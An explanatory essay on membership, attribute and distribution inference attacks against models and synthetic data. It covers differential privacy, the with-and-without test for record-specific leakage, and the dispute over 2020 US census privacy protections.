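# Membership and attribute inference attacks on generative models: what they measure and how that differs from utility

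## Models, training records and the two attacks

An inference attack on a machine learning model uses the model, or data the model produced, to work out something about a particular person. The attacker uses only what the model's owner has published or lets outsiders query, and does not break into the database behind the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the aim is to fill in a field of someone's record that the attacker does not know.

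Both attacks matter because many hospitals, statistics offices and companies now release a model or a file of artificial records in place of real records they cannot share. In England, for example, researchers can use the Simulacrum, a set of artificial cancer patient records that imitates the national disease registry. According to Health Data Insight's *Background* page on the project, these records contain no real patient information and so cannot identify a real person. Such assurances have to be checked for each release. In *Synthetic Data*, an explainer commissioned by the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) call it a common misconception that synthetic data is inherently private.

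### From a table of patients to a model

Imagine a hospital with a table of 10,000 patients, one row each, and four columns:

| Age | Postcode | Smoker | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4021 | yes | lung cancer |
| 37 | 4021 | no | asthma |
| 58 | 4055 | yes | chronic bronchitis |
| 92 | 4102 | no | sarcoidosis |

If the hospital trains a model on this table, each row is a training record and each patient in the table is a member. A non-member is someone from the same population whose record is not in the table, such as a patient whose record the hospital held back.

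A predictive model guesses one field of a record from others. Given a 64-year-old smoker from postcode 4021, it might return a probability for each diagnosis on its list, such as 31% for chronic bronchitis and 12% for lung cancer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its guesses for the training records are close to the true values. Training can also lead to overfitting, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes as the case where a model performs better on its training inputs than on other inputs from the same population. An attacker can look for this gap in performance.

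A generative model returns whole new records. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox of attacks on synthetic data, splits the typical generator for tables into a training step and a sampling step. A Bayesian network, an older type of generator that stores the table as a chain of conditional probabilities, is the simplest example. In the training step it might record how ages are distributed, then how common smoking is at each age, then how common each diagnosis is for each combination of age and smoking. In the sampling step it draws an age from the stored distribution, then a smoking status from the probabilities for that age, then a diagnosis from the probabilities for that age and smoking status. Repeating the sampling step 10,000 times gives the hospital a synthetic table of the original size in which no row belongs to a real person.

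Suppose 400 patients in the real table are smokers over 60, and 48 of them have lung cancer. The generator stores a lung cancer rate of 12% for this group. Without one of those 48 patients, it would have stored 11.8% (47 of 399), and nobody reading the synthetic table could tell the difference. The 92-year-old in postcode 4102 is more exposed. If no other patient in that postcode is over 90, and the generator stores probabilities at that level of detail, the sarcoidosis rate it stores is 100%, based on that one row. The synthetic table is then likely to contain several people in their nineties from 4102, all with sarcoidosis.

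Newer generators carry out the same two steps with far more parameters. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists generative adversarial networks, diffusion models and transformers among the types in use. Nobody can read a figure such as 12% or 100% directly from the parameters of these networks, which is one reason researchers test them by attacking them.

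### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker holds a record, often a complete one, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. An attacker with the complete record already has the diagnosis and learns only that the record was present. How much that reveals depends on the dataset. Jordon and colleagues contrast the 2021 UK census, where an attacker learns almost nothing from a person's presence, with a study that enrolled only smokers. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives drug trial participants and abortion clinic patients as examples of people whose presence in a dataset is the secret. If the hospital trained a generator only on its cancer registry, an employer who inferred that a job applicant was in the training data would learn that the applicant has or had cancer.

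The registry story needs one correction, which also affects how to read many published scores. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) ran a consensus process among thirteen privacy experts. Their paper, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, points out that the usual tests draw members and non-members from the same population. If that population is people with HIV, the attacker in the test already knows that every target has HIV and can learn only who took part in the study. To learn the diagnosis itself, the attacker must start from people with and without it. Pilgram and colleagues simulated both cases with figures for Ottawa, where a dataset of 1,000 came from 2,172 young people with HIV in a young population of 322,835. About 460 of 1,000 targets drawn from the 2,172 will be members, compared with about three of 1,000 drawn from all the city's young people. The attack's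 precision, the share of its "member" answers that are right, can be much lower in the city-wide case, and the usual test gives little information about it.

Membership inference has already changed policy. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. An attacker who has a person's DNA can use the same statistics to tell from a genetic study's published summary figures whether that person was in the study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in 2008 by putting such summaries behind access controls. In 2018 it reopened them for most of the studies it funds, with extra protection for cases such as isolated populations and stigmatising traits. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants,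 Empowering Researchers*, wrote that NIH knew of no reported case of anyone using the summaries this way outside research meant to show that it was possible. A policy proposal from NIH (2025) still lists these summaries among the data that typically should not need controls. So the people who run membership attacks appear to be mostly researchers and data owners measuring how much a model leaks.

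### Attribute inference

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker has part of a record and wants the rest. A neighbour may know a patient's age, postcode and smoking status and wonder about the diagnosis. An insurer may know the age, the postcode and, from a claim, the diagnosis, and want to know whether the customer smokes, because smokers pay more. The fields the attacker already has are the quasi-identifiers, and the data owner has to judge which fields these are. Pilgram and colleagues recommend basing privacy measurements on them, though two of the thirteen experts disagreed. One difficulty that came up was that some fields are hard to classify. Obesity is visible in a photograph, whereas interstitial nephropathy, a kidney disease, may be a term the patient has never heard.

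One simple way to run the attack on a synthetic table is to train a model on the synthetic rows to predict diagnosis, then give it the neighbour's three facts. An analyst with honest purposes would follow the same procedure.

Reconstruction is a separate attack that recovers entire records from a release without a particular target. Jordon and colleagues report that US Census Bureau researchers recovered exact records for 46% of the population from the published 2010 tables.

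### What the attacker can see

How well either attack works depends on the attacker's access. With no-box access, the attacker sees only the synthetic rows, as when the hospital posts a file of them on its website and releases nothing else. With white-box access, the attacker has the trained model, including its parameters.

Black-box access falls between these, but the term has two meanings, so two "black-box" scores can describe quite different attackers. For a predictive model, it means that the attacker can send in records and read the answers, as in the setting Shokri and colleagues studied. For synthetic tables, Houssiau and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows exactly which generator the hospital ran and can run it on other tables. Such an attacker can train reference models, some with the target's row and some without, and see what difference the row makes. Annamalai, Gadotti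 and Rocher (2023) note the conflicting meanings in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*. In the *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), a contest in attacking generators of synthetic tables, entrants in the black-box tracks had everything the white-box entrants had, including the synthetic output, except the models.

Researchers differ on which level of access is realistic. Annamalai and colleagues consider white-box attacks often unrealistic, since owners of synthetic data typically do not share the model. *Finding Connections* (2026), on synthetic databases made of several linked tables, goes further and treats no-box as the closest match to practice. Reference models take a lot of computing time in that setting, where a single training run of one modern generator took 48 hours on an H200, a data-centre processor. According to Ganev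 and De Cristofaro, however, vendors typically used a model to make one dataset and then discarded it until about 2022, whereas current products let customers query or retrain the model directly. Both views are probably right for the releases they describe. A statistics office that posts a file faces no-box attackers, while a vendor that sells access to a generator gives attackers a way to query it. In either case, a low score from a no-box attack is only a lower bound on what a better-equipped attacker could achieve.

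### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an attacker tests 200 people against the hospital's model, half of them members, with these results:

| | Attack answers "member" | Attack answers "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 60 | 40 |
| 100 non-members | 20 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, 20%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Random guessing would give 50%.

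Of the 80 people the attack labelled as members, 60 were, so its precision is 75%. That figure depends heavily on the even split between members and non-members, which is the standard design (the MIDST organisers used it too). If only one person in a hundred is a member, the same attack on 10,000 people correctly labels 60 of the 100 members and mislabels 1,980 of the 9,900 non-members, so its precision drops to about 3%.

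Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels records above a chosen threshold as members. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC compares pairs, it does not depend on how many members and non-members the test contains.

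### Utility

Utility is how well a release preserves the patterns that legitimate users need. A hospital could make its synthetic table perfectly safe by filling it with random numbers, but the table would have no utility. The patterns users most often need from tables are cross-tabulations, also called marginals, which give the fraction of people with a certain combination of values. Annamalai and colleagues count these among the most important statistics that people compute on tabular data. If 1.9% of the hospital's real patients are smokers over 60 with chronic bronchitis, and 1.8% of the synthetic ones are, the release has preserved that entry well.

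The other common check is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. An analyst trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict diagnosis from the other three fields, then tests it on real patients' records. If it gets 70% of them right, and a classifier trained on the real table gets 72%, the synthetic table is nearly as useful as the real one for this task. Jordon and colleagues use *utility* only for task-based checks like this one and call direct statistical resemblance *fidelity*, but much of the literature uses *utility* for both.

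### Differential privacy

Attacks measure leakage after the fact. Differential privacy limits it in advance, by requiring that a procedure's output be almost as likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as training a generator and sampling a synthetic table from it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

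$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D') \in S].$$

A common relaxation adds a very small constant δ to the right-hand side. To meet the condition, developers usually add random noise during training.

The protection depends heavily on the size of ε. Suppose that, without the 92-year-old's record, the synthetic table would have a 10% chance of containing a nonagenarian with sarcoidosis. Adding the record can raise that chance to at most 11% with ε = 0.1, 27% with ε = 1, and about 95% with ε = 3, which is little protection. Dwork and colleagues advise thinking of ε as a small constant no larger than 1. The experts whom Pilgram and colleagues consulted agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that owners of differentially private data should otherwise evaluate it like any other synthetic data.

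Much of the measurement therefore depends on the attacks, but a successful attack is hard to interpret. Suppose the neighbour uses the synthetic table and three facts about a 64-year-old smoker and correctly guesses that the patient has chronic bronchitis. The guess may have come from a pattern that holds for older smokers in general, in which case it would have been just as good if this patient had never been to the hospital. Or it may have come from the patient's own record in the training data.

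## Learning about a population and learning about a record

A clinical study finds that smokers develop lung disease more often than other people. An insurer learns this from the study, raises its premiums for smokers and lowers them for everyone else. Alice smokes, so her premium goes up whether or not she was a patient in the study. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy*, use this example to show that a release can change what strangers conclude about a person even if it used none of her data. The insurer has made a population inference. If Alice had taken part and the insurer had worked out her scan results from the study's tables, that would have been record-specific leakage.

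### Why no useful release can prevent every inference

The insurer learns something about Alice either way. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard that would rule out both kinds of learning. It said, roughly, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. The smoking study fails this standard for every smoker. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that the problem is general.

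In their illustration, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little on its own, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

The proof does the same thing for any release and any secret. Suppose what readers learn from the release, written as a string of yes-or-no answers, is 0110, and a secret about some person is 1011. Comparing the two digit by digit, with 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, gives 1101, which the attacker receives as outside knowledge. If the answers are unpredictable, an attacker without the release learns nothing about the secret from 1101, because every four-digit secret fits it equally well.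 An attacker with the release compares 1101 with 0110 in the same way and recovers 1011.

Real answers are somewhat predictable, so Dwork and Naor first extract a nearly random string from them. Adding noise to the release does not avoid the result, because a second version of the proof tolerates errors in the answers. The result applies to every release except those that teach readers nothing, such as an empty file or pure noise.

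Dwork and Naor call the attacker in the proof "arguably contrived", and it is hard to imagine anyone handing out strings like 1101. The theorem shows that Dalenius's standard is unattainable, but it doesn't estimate how often real releases do harm. Cormode (2010) points out in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* that a much more ordinary attacker is enough. Instead of knowing the odd fact about Lithuanian women, this attacker assumes that Gross's height depends on her age, sex and ethnicity in much the same way as other people's does. Anyone can make that assumption and use a survey to learn how height varies with those attributes.

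### The with-and-without test

An attacker could learn Gross's height even if she had never been in the database, so Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry, two of the inventors of differential privacy, replaced the absolute promise with a relative one. Any consequence of a release should be almost equally likely whether or not a person's record is included.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith turned this into a comparison between two states of belief. The attacker starts with a belief $b$ about the dataset, which can include any outside knowledge. The hospital runs a procedure $M$ on its real dataset and publishes the output $t$. By Bayes' rule, the attacker now gives each possible dataset $D$ the probability

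$$\bar b_0[D \mid t] = \frac{P[M(D)=t]\; b[D]}{\sum_{D'} P[M(D')=t]\; b[D']}.$$

Now imagine that the hospital had put a fixed placeholder where person $i$'s record stood, and had published the same $t$. Write $D_{-i}$ for the dataset with the placeholder. The attacker would have concluded

$$\bar b_i[D \mid t] = \frac{P[M(D_{-i})=t]\; b[D]}{\sum_{D'} P[M(D'_{-i})=t]\; b[D']}.$$

The release passes for person $i$ if these two beliefs are close. Kasiviswanathan and Smith measure closeness by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the same event. They also prove that requiring this closeness for every person, output and starting belief is essentially equivalent to differential privacy. The test does not compare the attacker's beliefs before and after the release, so it does not count the large change in the insurer's belief about Alice.

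The neighbour of a 64-year-old smoker in the hospital's table starts out thinking the patient has a 2% chance of lung cancer. The rate for smokers over 60 is 12% in the synthetic table, and would have been 11.8% without this patient's row. The neighbour ends up near 12% either way, so almost all of the change is population inference. For the 92-year-old in postcode 4102, suppose the neighbour starts at 5% for sarcoidosis, and the synthetic table has a 90% chance of showing nonagenarians with sarcoidosis if the patient's record lists it and a 10% chance otherwise. The table does show them. With the record in the data, the neighbour's belief rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. With the placeholder in its place, the table would have been equally likely whatever the patient had, so the belief stays at 5%. The 27-point gap is record-specific leakage.

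The test has to hold for every output, not just on average. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes that person's full record. In a table of 10,000 patients, this always exposes someone, but it looks harmless on average because any one patient has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure.

Researchers disagree more about whether the test should also hold for every starting belief. An attacker who already knew the diagnoses of the other 399 smokers over 60 could subtract them from an exact count of lung cancer cases and learn the last patient's diagnosis. Differential privacy guards against this attacker. In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues consider this protection excessive in some settings. If Facebook published the exact average income of its users, they argue, nobody could work out one user's income without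 knowing an implausible amount about millions of others. Their alternative keeps the with-and-without comparison but requires it to hold only for a stated set of beliefs that attackers might have. This allows some exact releases, but the protection depends on being right about what attackers know.

A data owner can also run a rough version of the test. In *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer propose training a model on the released data to predict a sensitive field for one person, then removing that person's record, generating the release again and repeating the prediction. If the two sets of predicted probabilities are similar, the inference came from other people's records. They acknowledge that this is weaker than differential privacy because it covers only one dataset, one sensitive field and the tester's chosen prediction model.

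### From the test to a verdict

Many privacy researchers go further and conclude that a population inference does not violate anyone's privacy. Their argument needs three premises, though they rarely state the third.

1. A release cannot violate the privacy of a person whose data it did not use.
2. A population inference about a person would be as accurate if her record had been left out.
3. If two releases support the same conclusions about a person, then either both violate her privacy or neither does.

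Premise 2 holds by definition, so the practical task is to show that a particular guess is a population inference. Premise 3 seems right as long as privacy is about what other people learn. A patient who objects that the hospital used her record without asking has a separate complaint about collection, which would stand even if nobody inferred anything.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Bassily and colleagues start from it because learning about populations is the main purpose of many statistical studies, and a definition of privacy that forbids such learning would rule out those studies. They also find it counter-intuitive to say that someone's privacy is violated when the same thing would happen whether or not she takes part.

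McSherry made the same point by distinguishing two kinds of information, in what OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists as a 2016 blog post responding to inference attacks on machine learning. According to Acs and colleagues, he reserves "private" for "secrets that you can keep by withholding your data". "Personal" information is also about you, but others can infer it from datasets that never included you. Alice's scan results are private in this sense, while her raised risk of lung disease is personal. To keep that risk secret, she would have to hide that she smokes, because refusing to join a study would not conceal it.

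### The 2021 dispute over census data

The US Census Bureau decided to protect the 2020 census with a differentially private system that adds noise to the published counts. In April 2021 it released trial data made by running the 2010 census through the new system. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, examined how the noise would affect the drawing of electoral districts. As part of their analysis, they predicted the race of individual voters, which experts in voting rights cases often have to do because most states' voter lists do not record race.

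The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from a voter's surname and adjusts for the address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a Black American is ten times as likely as a White American to live on this voter's census block. The odds that the voter is Black rise from 4:6 to 40:6, a probability of 87%.

North Carolina's voter file records race as reported by voters, so Kenny and colleagues could check the predictions for about 5.8 million people. Using surname and address, they misclassified 15.1% of voters with the original 2010 data, 15.1% with the trial data at ε = 12.2, and 15.6% with the trial data at the stricter ε = 4.5. Adding first and middle names reduced the error to about 10% with all three datasets. They concluded that the new system might satisfy differential privacy without preventing accurate prediction of sensitive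 attributes.

Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography including Dwork and Naor, had already replied to an earlier draft. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, they wrote that the draft confused statistical inference with a privacy violation. Anyone who learns that a 40-year-old Mr S. smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer, a link researchers established before he was born. Calling this a violation of his privacy is, in their words, "to define science to be a privacy attack". They welcomed the equal error rates, because the noise was meant to hide individuals and leave the patterns intact. They also noted that a BISG prediction changes when a voter moves across the country or takes a new name, so the prediction is about the name and the place rather than the voter.

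Kenny and colleagues accepted part of this. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, agreed that accurate predictions do not breach differential privacy and admitted that some of the draft's language had been too strong. They denied that this settled the matter. The Bureau had wanted to stop people from inferring respondents' race, and the public might care about absolute disclosure risk, meaning how confidently an intruder can identify someone's attribute once the data is out. So they compared predictions with and without the census data, this time at the final setting of ε = 19.61:

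| Names used | Error without census data | Error with census data |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| First and last | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| First, middle and last | 19.0% | 10.2% |

The first row overstates how much the census reveals. About 70% of the voters in the file are White, so guessing "White" every time would be wrong only about 30% of the time. The last row is the fairest comparison, and there the census data still removes almost half the errors.

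But this comparison removes the whole census, whereas the with-and-without test removes one person's form. On a block of 100 residents, one form changes the racial shares by about a percentage point. The table is consistent with the position of Bun and colleagues, who never denied that census data improves predictions. The two groups largely agree on the facts and disagree about premise 1. Kenny and colleagues have the stronger argument about the formal guarantee. At ε = 19.61, it allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 328 million. The true effect of one form may be tiny, but differential privacy does not establish that at this setting.

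The argument continued after the census data came out. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), written by current and former Bureau officials and academic co-authors, compared three measures of risk: absolute risk, the change in belief from before a release to after it, and the with-and-without comparison. It listed properties that a good measure should have and found that none of the three has them all, that the with-and-without comparison has the most, and that absolute risk has the fewest. One property is that an uninformative release should count as harmless. An absolute measure can lack this property. If 95% of a town speaks Spanish, an intruder who guesses that a resident speaks Spanish is right 95% of the time, even if the release is an empty file.

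In a March 2024 letter, *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues objected that the officials had set up a false dichotomy between statistical inference, such as BISG, and the reconstruction of census records from published tables. They wrote that reconstruction is itself a form of statistical inference and that an attacker could combine the two. They are right that the technique does not determine whether an attacker has learned about a population or about a record. A reconstructed record can be correct merely because it matches what most people on the block are like, and a BISG prediction for a block with a single household depends on that household's own forms. Telling such cases apart requires checking whether the answer changes when the person's record is removed.

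### Harm to people who never took part

Cormode tried to show how much a differentially private release can still reveal. He took a census-like survey of 30,718 adults and supposed that its owner publishes only noisy counts, such as how many people in each occupation have a given level of education. From these counts he built a classifier that guesses a person's occupation from the other fields. Always guessing the most common of the 14 occupations would be right for 13% of the people, and the classifier beat this even at ε = 0.01, a very strict privacy setting. When he repeated the experiment with marital status, the classifier had more than 80% confidence in its guesses for about 8,000 people, a quarter of the survey. Across his experiments, accuracy reached 85% on some subsets of high-confidence guesses.

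Noise barely weakens this attack. With ε between 0.1 and 1, it changes each count by a one- or two-digit amount, which is enough to hide one person but small next to a pattern that thousands of people share. Cormode also tested the classifier on people whose data he had held out. It was about as accurate for them, so they were about as exposed even though they had contributed nothing. He argues that an attacker who is confident of having learned someone's private information does not care whether that person contributed to the study behind it.

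Researchers who defend this distinction accept that learning about a population can harm people. Dwork and Naor write that a bad disclosure can still happen to someone under differential privacy, which guarantees only that her own data will not be the cause. Acs and colleagues want an ethics committee to review even releases that allow only group inferences, because some of those inferences could be used to discriminate. In *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014), Ji, Lipton and Elkan say it may violate population privacy to reveal that members of some family are highly susceptible to a genetic condition, and it violates individual privacy to reveal that a particular patient has the condition. They use the word *privacy* only for individual privacy because, they argue, a person cannot easily protect herself against violations of population privacy.

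This seems to me the right way to divide the work, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for harm from what a study reveals about a population. If Alice pays more for insurance because of the smoking study, deleting her record would not help her, but a rule about what insurers may use would. That is a good reason to keep this kind of harm separate when measuring how much a model leaks about individual records. The classifier in Cormode's survey was possible only because of the participants' combined answers, though no one participant's answers made a difference.

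Cormode adds that the pattern itself may be new to the attacker. No attacker would repeat a genetic study that took many years and cost millions just to learn one person's disease risk, but once the statistics are published, the attacker gets the classifier for free. By Dalenius's standard this is a disclosure, since the inference was impossible before the release. Bassily and colleagues reply that the same standard would have suppressed the link between smoking and cancer, because the link lets people conclude more about a known smoker. I think this reply refutes the standard but not Cormode's observation. Whoever decides whether to publish a genetic study should consider what strangers will be able to do with it, but the size of that effect doesn't show whether the study leaked a participant's record.

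### Relatives, neighbours and small groups

The test removes one record, but the remaining records can reveal the same information about that person. Suppose a clinic publishes a noisy count of flu cases, and in one family of five, either everyone has flu or no one does. Removing the father's record changes the count by at most one, which noise can hide. But if he has flu, the count is five higher than if he didn't, because the whole family has it. Dwork and Naor note that for a group of $c$ people, the protection weakens to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon c}$. At ε = 1, that factor is 2.7 for the father's record alone and 148 for all five family records.

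*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) measures inferential privacy as the largest factor by which a release can multiply an attacker's belief that a person's record holds a particular value. If people's records are independent, this factor is the same as the one that differential privacy allows. It can be far larger if the attacker is unsure about a general rate, such as how common cancer is among smokers. The factor stays moderate when each person's data depends on only a few others' data, or only weakly on many others'. In some models of spreading influence, however, it grows slowly with ε up to a critical point and then rises sharply.

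That result also applies to the census dispute. Kenny and colleagues found that the census data changed their estimate of one voter's race by a factor of 1,078. In 2022 they described this as precisely the quantity that differential privacy limits, which would be true if neighbours' records were independent. But an attacker who does not know a block's racial make-up learns about each resident from all the others' records, and differential privacy does not limit that.

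Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala generalised differential privacy by comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after the release under stated assumptions about the data. Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* introduced a variant called dependent differential privacy. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, offers a causal version of the definition. The simplest proposal, from Bassily and colleagues, is to test the effect of removing a whole group's records instead of one person's. If several schools contribute pupils' records to a study, a school may want a guarantee that the study reveals no more about any of its pupils than if the whole school had not taken part. For the flu count, the clinic would test the effect of removing the whole family.

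The test then depends on how large a group is removed, and no size is the obvious choice. Removing a person's whole family extends the protection to households, but removing all smokers erases the link between smoking and cancer. Acs and colleagues face the same difficulty in judging which inferences to allow. They write that a rule about how smoking affects mortality should clearly be acceptable, while an inference about the inhabitants of one building may or may not be, depending on the building's size.

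Jarmin and colleagues give an example that is a hard case for the one-record test. A dataset shows that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer. If any one of them is removed, the data still shows nine out of nine, and an attacker who extends the pattern to the missing man reaches the same conclusion. The one-record test therefore treats this as a population inference. Jarmin and colleagues count it as a prohibited disclosure, and few people would disagree. Adding noise resolves part of the conflict, because noise strong enough to hide one person also blurs a group of ten. At ε = 0.1, the group's protection factor is still only $e^{1}$, or 2.7. At ε = 1 it is about 22,000, which leaves the group with practically no formal protection.

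For small groups, the difference between learning about a population and learning about a record is one of degree. I think the distinction still holds, because most attackers' guesses in published tests can be placed nearer one or the other. The link between smoking and cancer rests on very many people, while the sarcoidosis inference rests on one. But anyone who reports that an attack found "only" population patterns should say how many people those patterns came from.

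### A secret about the whole training set

Distribution inference attacks try to learn a fact about the training data as a whole. An attacker might want to know what share of a hospital's patients caught an infection on its wards, or whether most of a firm's customers are women. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu et al., 2023) describes a simple version for predictive models. The attacker trains some models on data with one candidate mix, such as half women, and others on data with another, such as 70% women. The attacker then feeds the same inputs to all of them and to the victim's model, and picks the mix whose models give probabilities closest to those of the victim's model. This attack beat the best earlier ones, including some that had access to the victim model's parameters.

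Differential privacy was a poor defence. It reduced the leakage at first, but mostly because the attacker had trained its models without noise, so they no longer resembled the victim's. When the attacker also trained with differential privacy, the leakage score was 2.9 at ε = 1 and 4.8 at the much stricter ε = 0.12, compared with 4.2 without noise. This is expected, since leaving out any one of 10,000 customers barely changes the share of women among them.

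By the one-record test, nothing has leaked about any customer, and I think that is correct. The firm may still object, and Premise 1 does not rule out its complaint, because the model did use the firm's data. Measuring the firm's exposure would require treating the firm as the participant and removing all its records, which usually leaves no model to publish. Bassily and colleagues note this problem for a study of several financial firms' assets, and suggest requiring only that some ambiguity remain about each firm's data. A data owner who wants to keep the mix secret therefore needs a separate guarantee from the one designed for individuals.

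### A stranger's age

Suppose someone pastes a stranger's forum posts into a language model and asks how old the writer is. The posts mention a cassette recorder, a first job before the internet and a bad knee, and the model outputs "late fifties". If the stranger's writing was never in the training data, the model can only have relied on the posts and general knowledge of how people of different ages write and what they remember. Under the premises above, training the model did not violate the stranger's privacy.

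The stranger's writing may well have been in the training data. If the model was trained on a large part of the web, that data could have included an old profile page with a date of birth on it, and a correct answer looks the same whether the model recalled it or inferred it. Retraining without that person's writing would settle the question, but it would be absurdly expensive. A cheaper check would use a model whose training data ended before the stranger first posted anything. If that model does about as well, memory probably contributed little to the original answer.

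Even if the check finds no problem, many people would still feel that something had gone wrong, and Cormode's point about effort explains why. Guessing strangers' ages from their prose used to take a skilled reader an afternoon. Now it takes seconds and can be done to thousands of people. Under this distinction, the responsibility lies with the person who pasted in the posts and asked, and perhaps with the company that answers such questions, rather than with the training data. Filtering the stranger's record out of the next model's training data would change nothing.

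### What European guidance asks about inference

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. In April 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, published an opinion that gave three risks to check when deciding whether data is anonymous. Singling out means isolating a person's records, linkability means being able to connect two records about the same person or group, and inference means deducing, "with significant probability", the value of one attribute from the values of others.

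That last criterion does not distinguish learning about a population from learning about a record. An insurer who deduces a raised cancer risk from a customer's smoking habit falls under its wording, whether or not the customer was in the data. Acs and colleagues object that on a broad reading only useless datasets could pass, because people publish data so that others can find links between attributes. They add that the criterion could be narrowed to inferences about "specific" people with "sufficient" accuracy, but then someone has to set those thresholds. They would ask first whether an inference rests on the records of one or a few people or on a large group, and then whether it could do serious harm. Their with-and-without procedure addresses only the first question, and they consider the second partly a matter of ethics and law.

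## Membership inference as a test about one record

Membership inference is a way to run the with-and-without test. Unlike the procedure from Acs and colleagues, it needs no sensitive field and no model to predict that field. In a fair test, the record's effect on the model is the attacker's only evidence of whether the record was in the training data. To measure an attacker's success, researchers use a privacy game, a formal experiment in which a challenger hides a fact and the attacker tries to guess it.

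### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined the version that most later researchers have followed or adapted. With the hospital as the example, it runs like this:

1. The challenger draws 10,000 patients at random from the population and trains a model on their records.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
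3. On heads, the challenger picks one of the 10,000 training records at random. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The attacker gets this record, access to the model, the size of the training set and a statistical description of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

The score is the membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The earlier attack on 200 people, with rates of 60% and 20%, has an advantage of 0.4. Because the coin is fair, the advantage also equals twice the accuracy (70% here) minus one. Someone who always answers "member" has both rates at 100% and an advantage of zero.

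The game measures record-specific leakage because members and non-members come from the same population. If the challenger drew non-members from another city, the attacker could win by checking postcodes, without using the model. When both come from the same population, a 64-year-old smoker is equally likely to be drawn whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the record alone doesn't reveal membership. The attacker may learn a lot about smoking and cancer from the model, but that knowledge applies equally to members and non-members, so subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate cancels its effect.

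Yeom and colleagues prove an exact link between the advantage and the with-and-without test. Testing an outsider against the hospital's model is statistically the same as testing one of the hospital's patients against a model that the challenger retrained with a stranger in that patient's place. The advantage is therefore the average change in how often the attacker answers "member" about a patient when the challenger swaps that patient's record for someone else's.

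In step 3, the fresh record could by chance match one already in the training set, and the attacker then gets no credit for answering "member". Excluding records that appear in the training set would avoid this, but it could let the attacker answer without using the model. Suppose thousands of people share the record "37, 4021, no, asthma". At least one of them is almost certainly in the training set, so under that rule the record would almost never appear after tails, and the attacker could safely answer "member". Yeom and colleagues instead accept a slightly lower maximum score.

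### Loss thresholds and shadow models

Statisticians ran this kind of test on published averages before anyone tried it on machine learning models. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues) analyses a simple attack on a table that gives the average of each of many yes-or-no traits, such as genetic variants, in a group of patients. The attacker codes the target's traits as +1 or −1, multiplies each by the published average and adds up the results. The attacker then does the same for one random person from the population, to see what total to expect from somebody who was not in the data. If the target's total is higher by a large enough margin, the attacker concludes that the target was in the group. With 10,000 independent traits, a margin of 743 keeps the false positive rate at or below one in a thousand, however inaccurate the published averages are.

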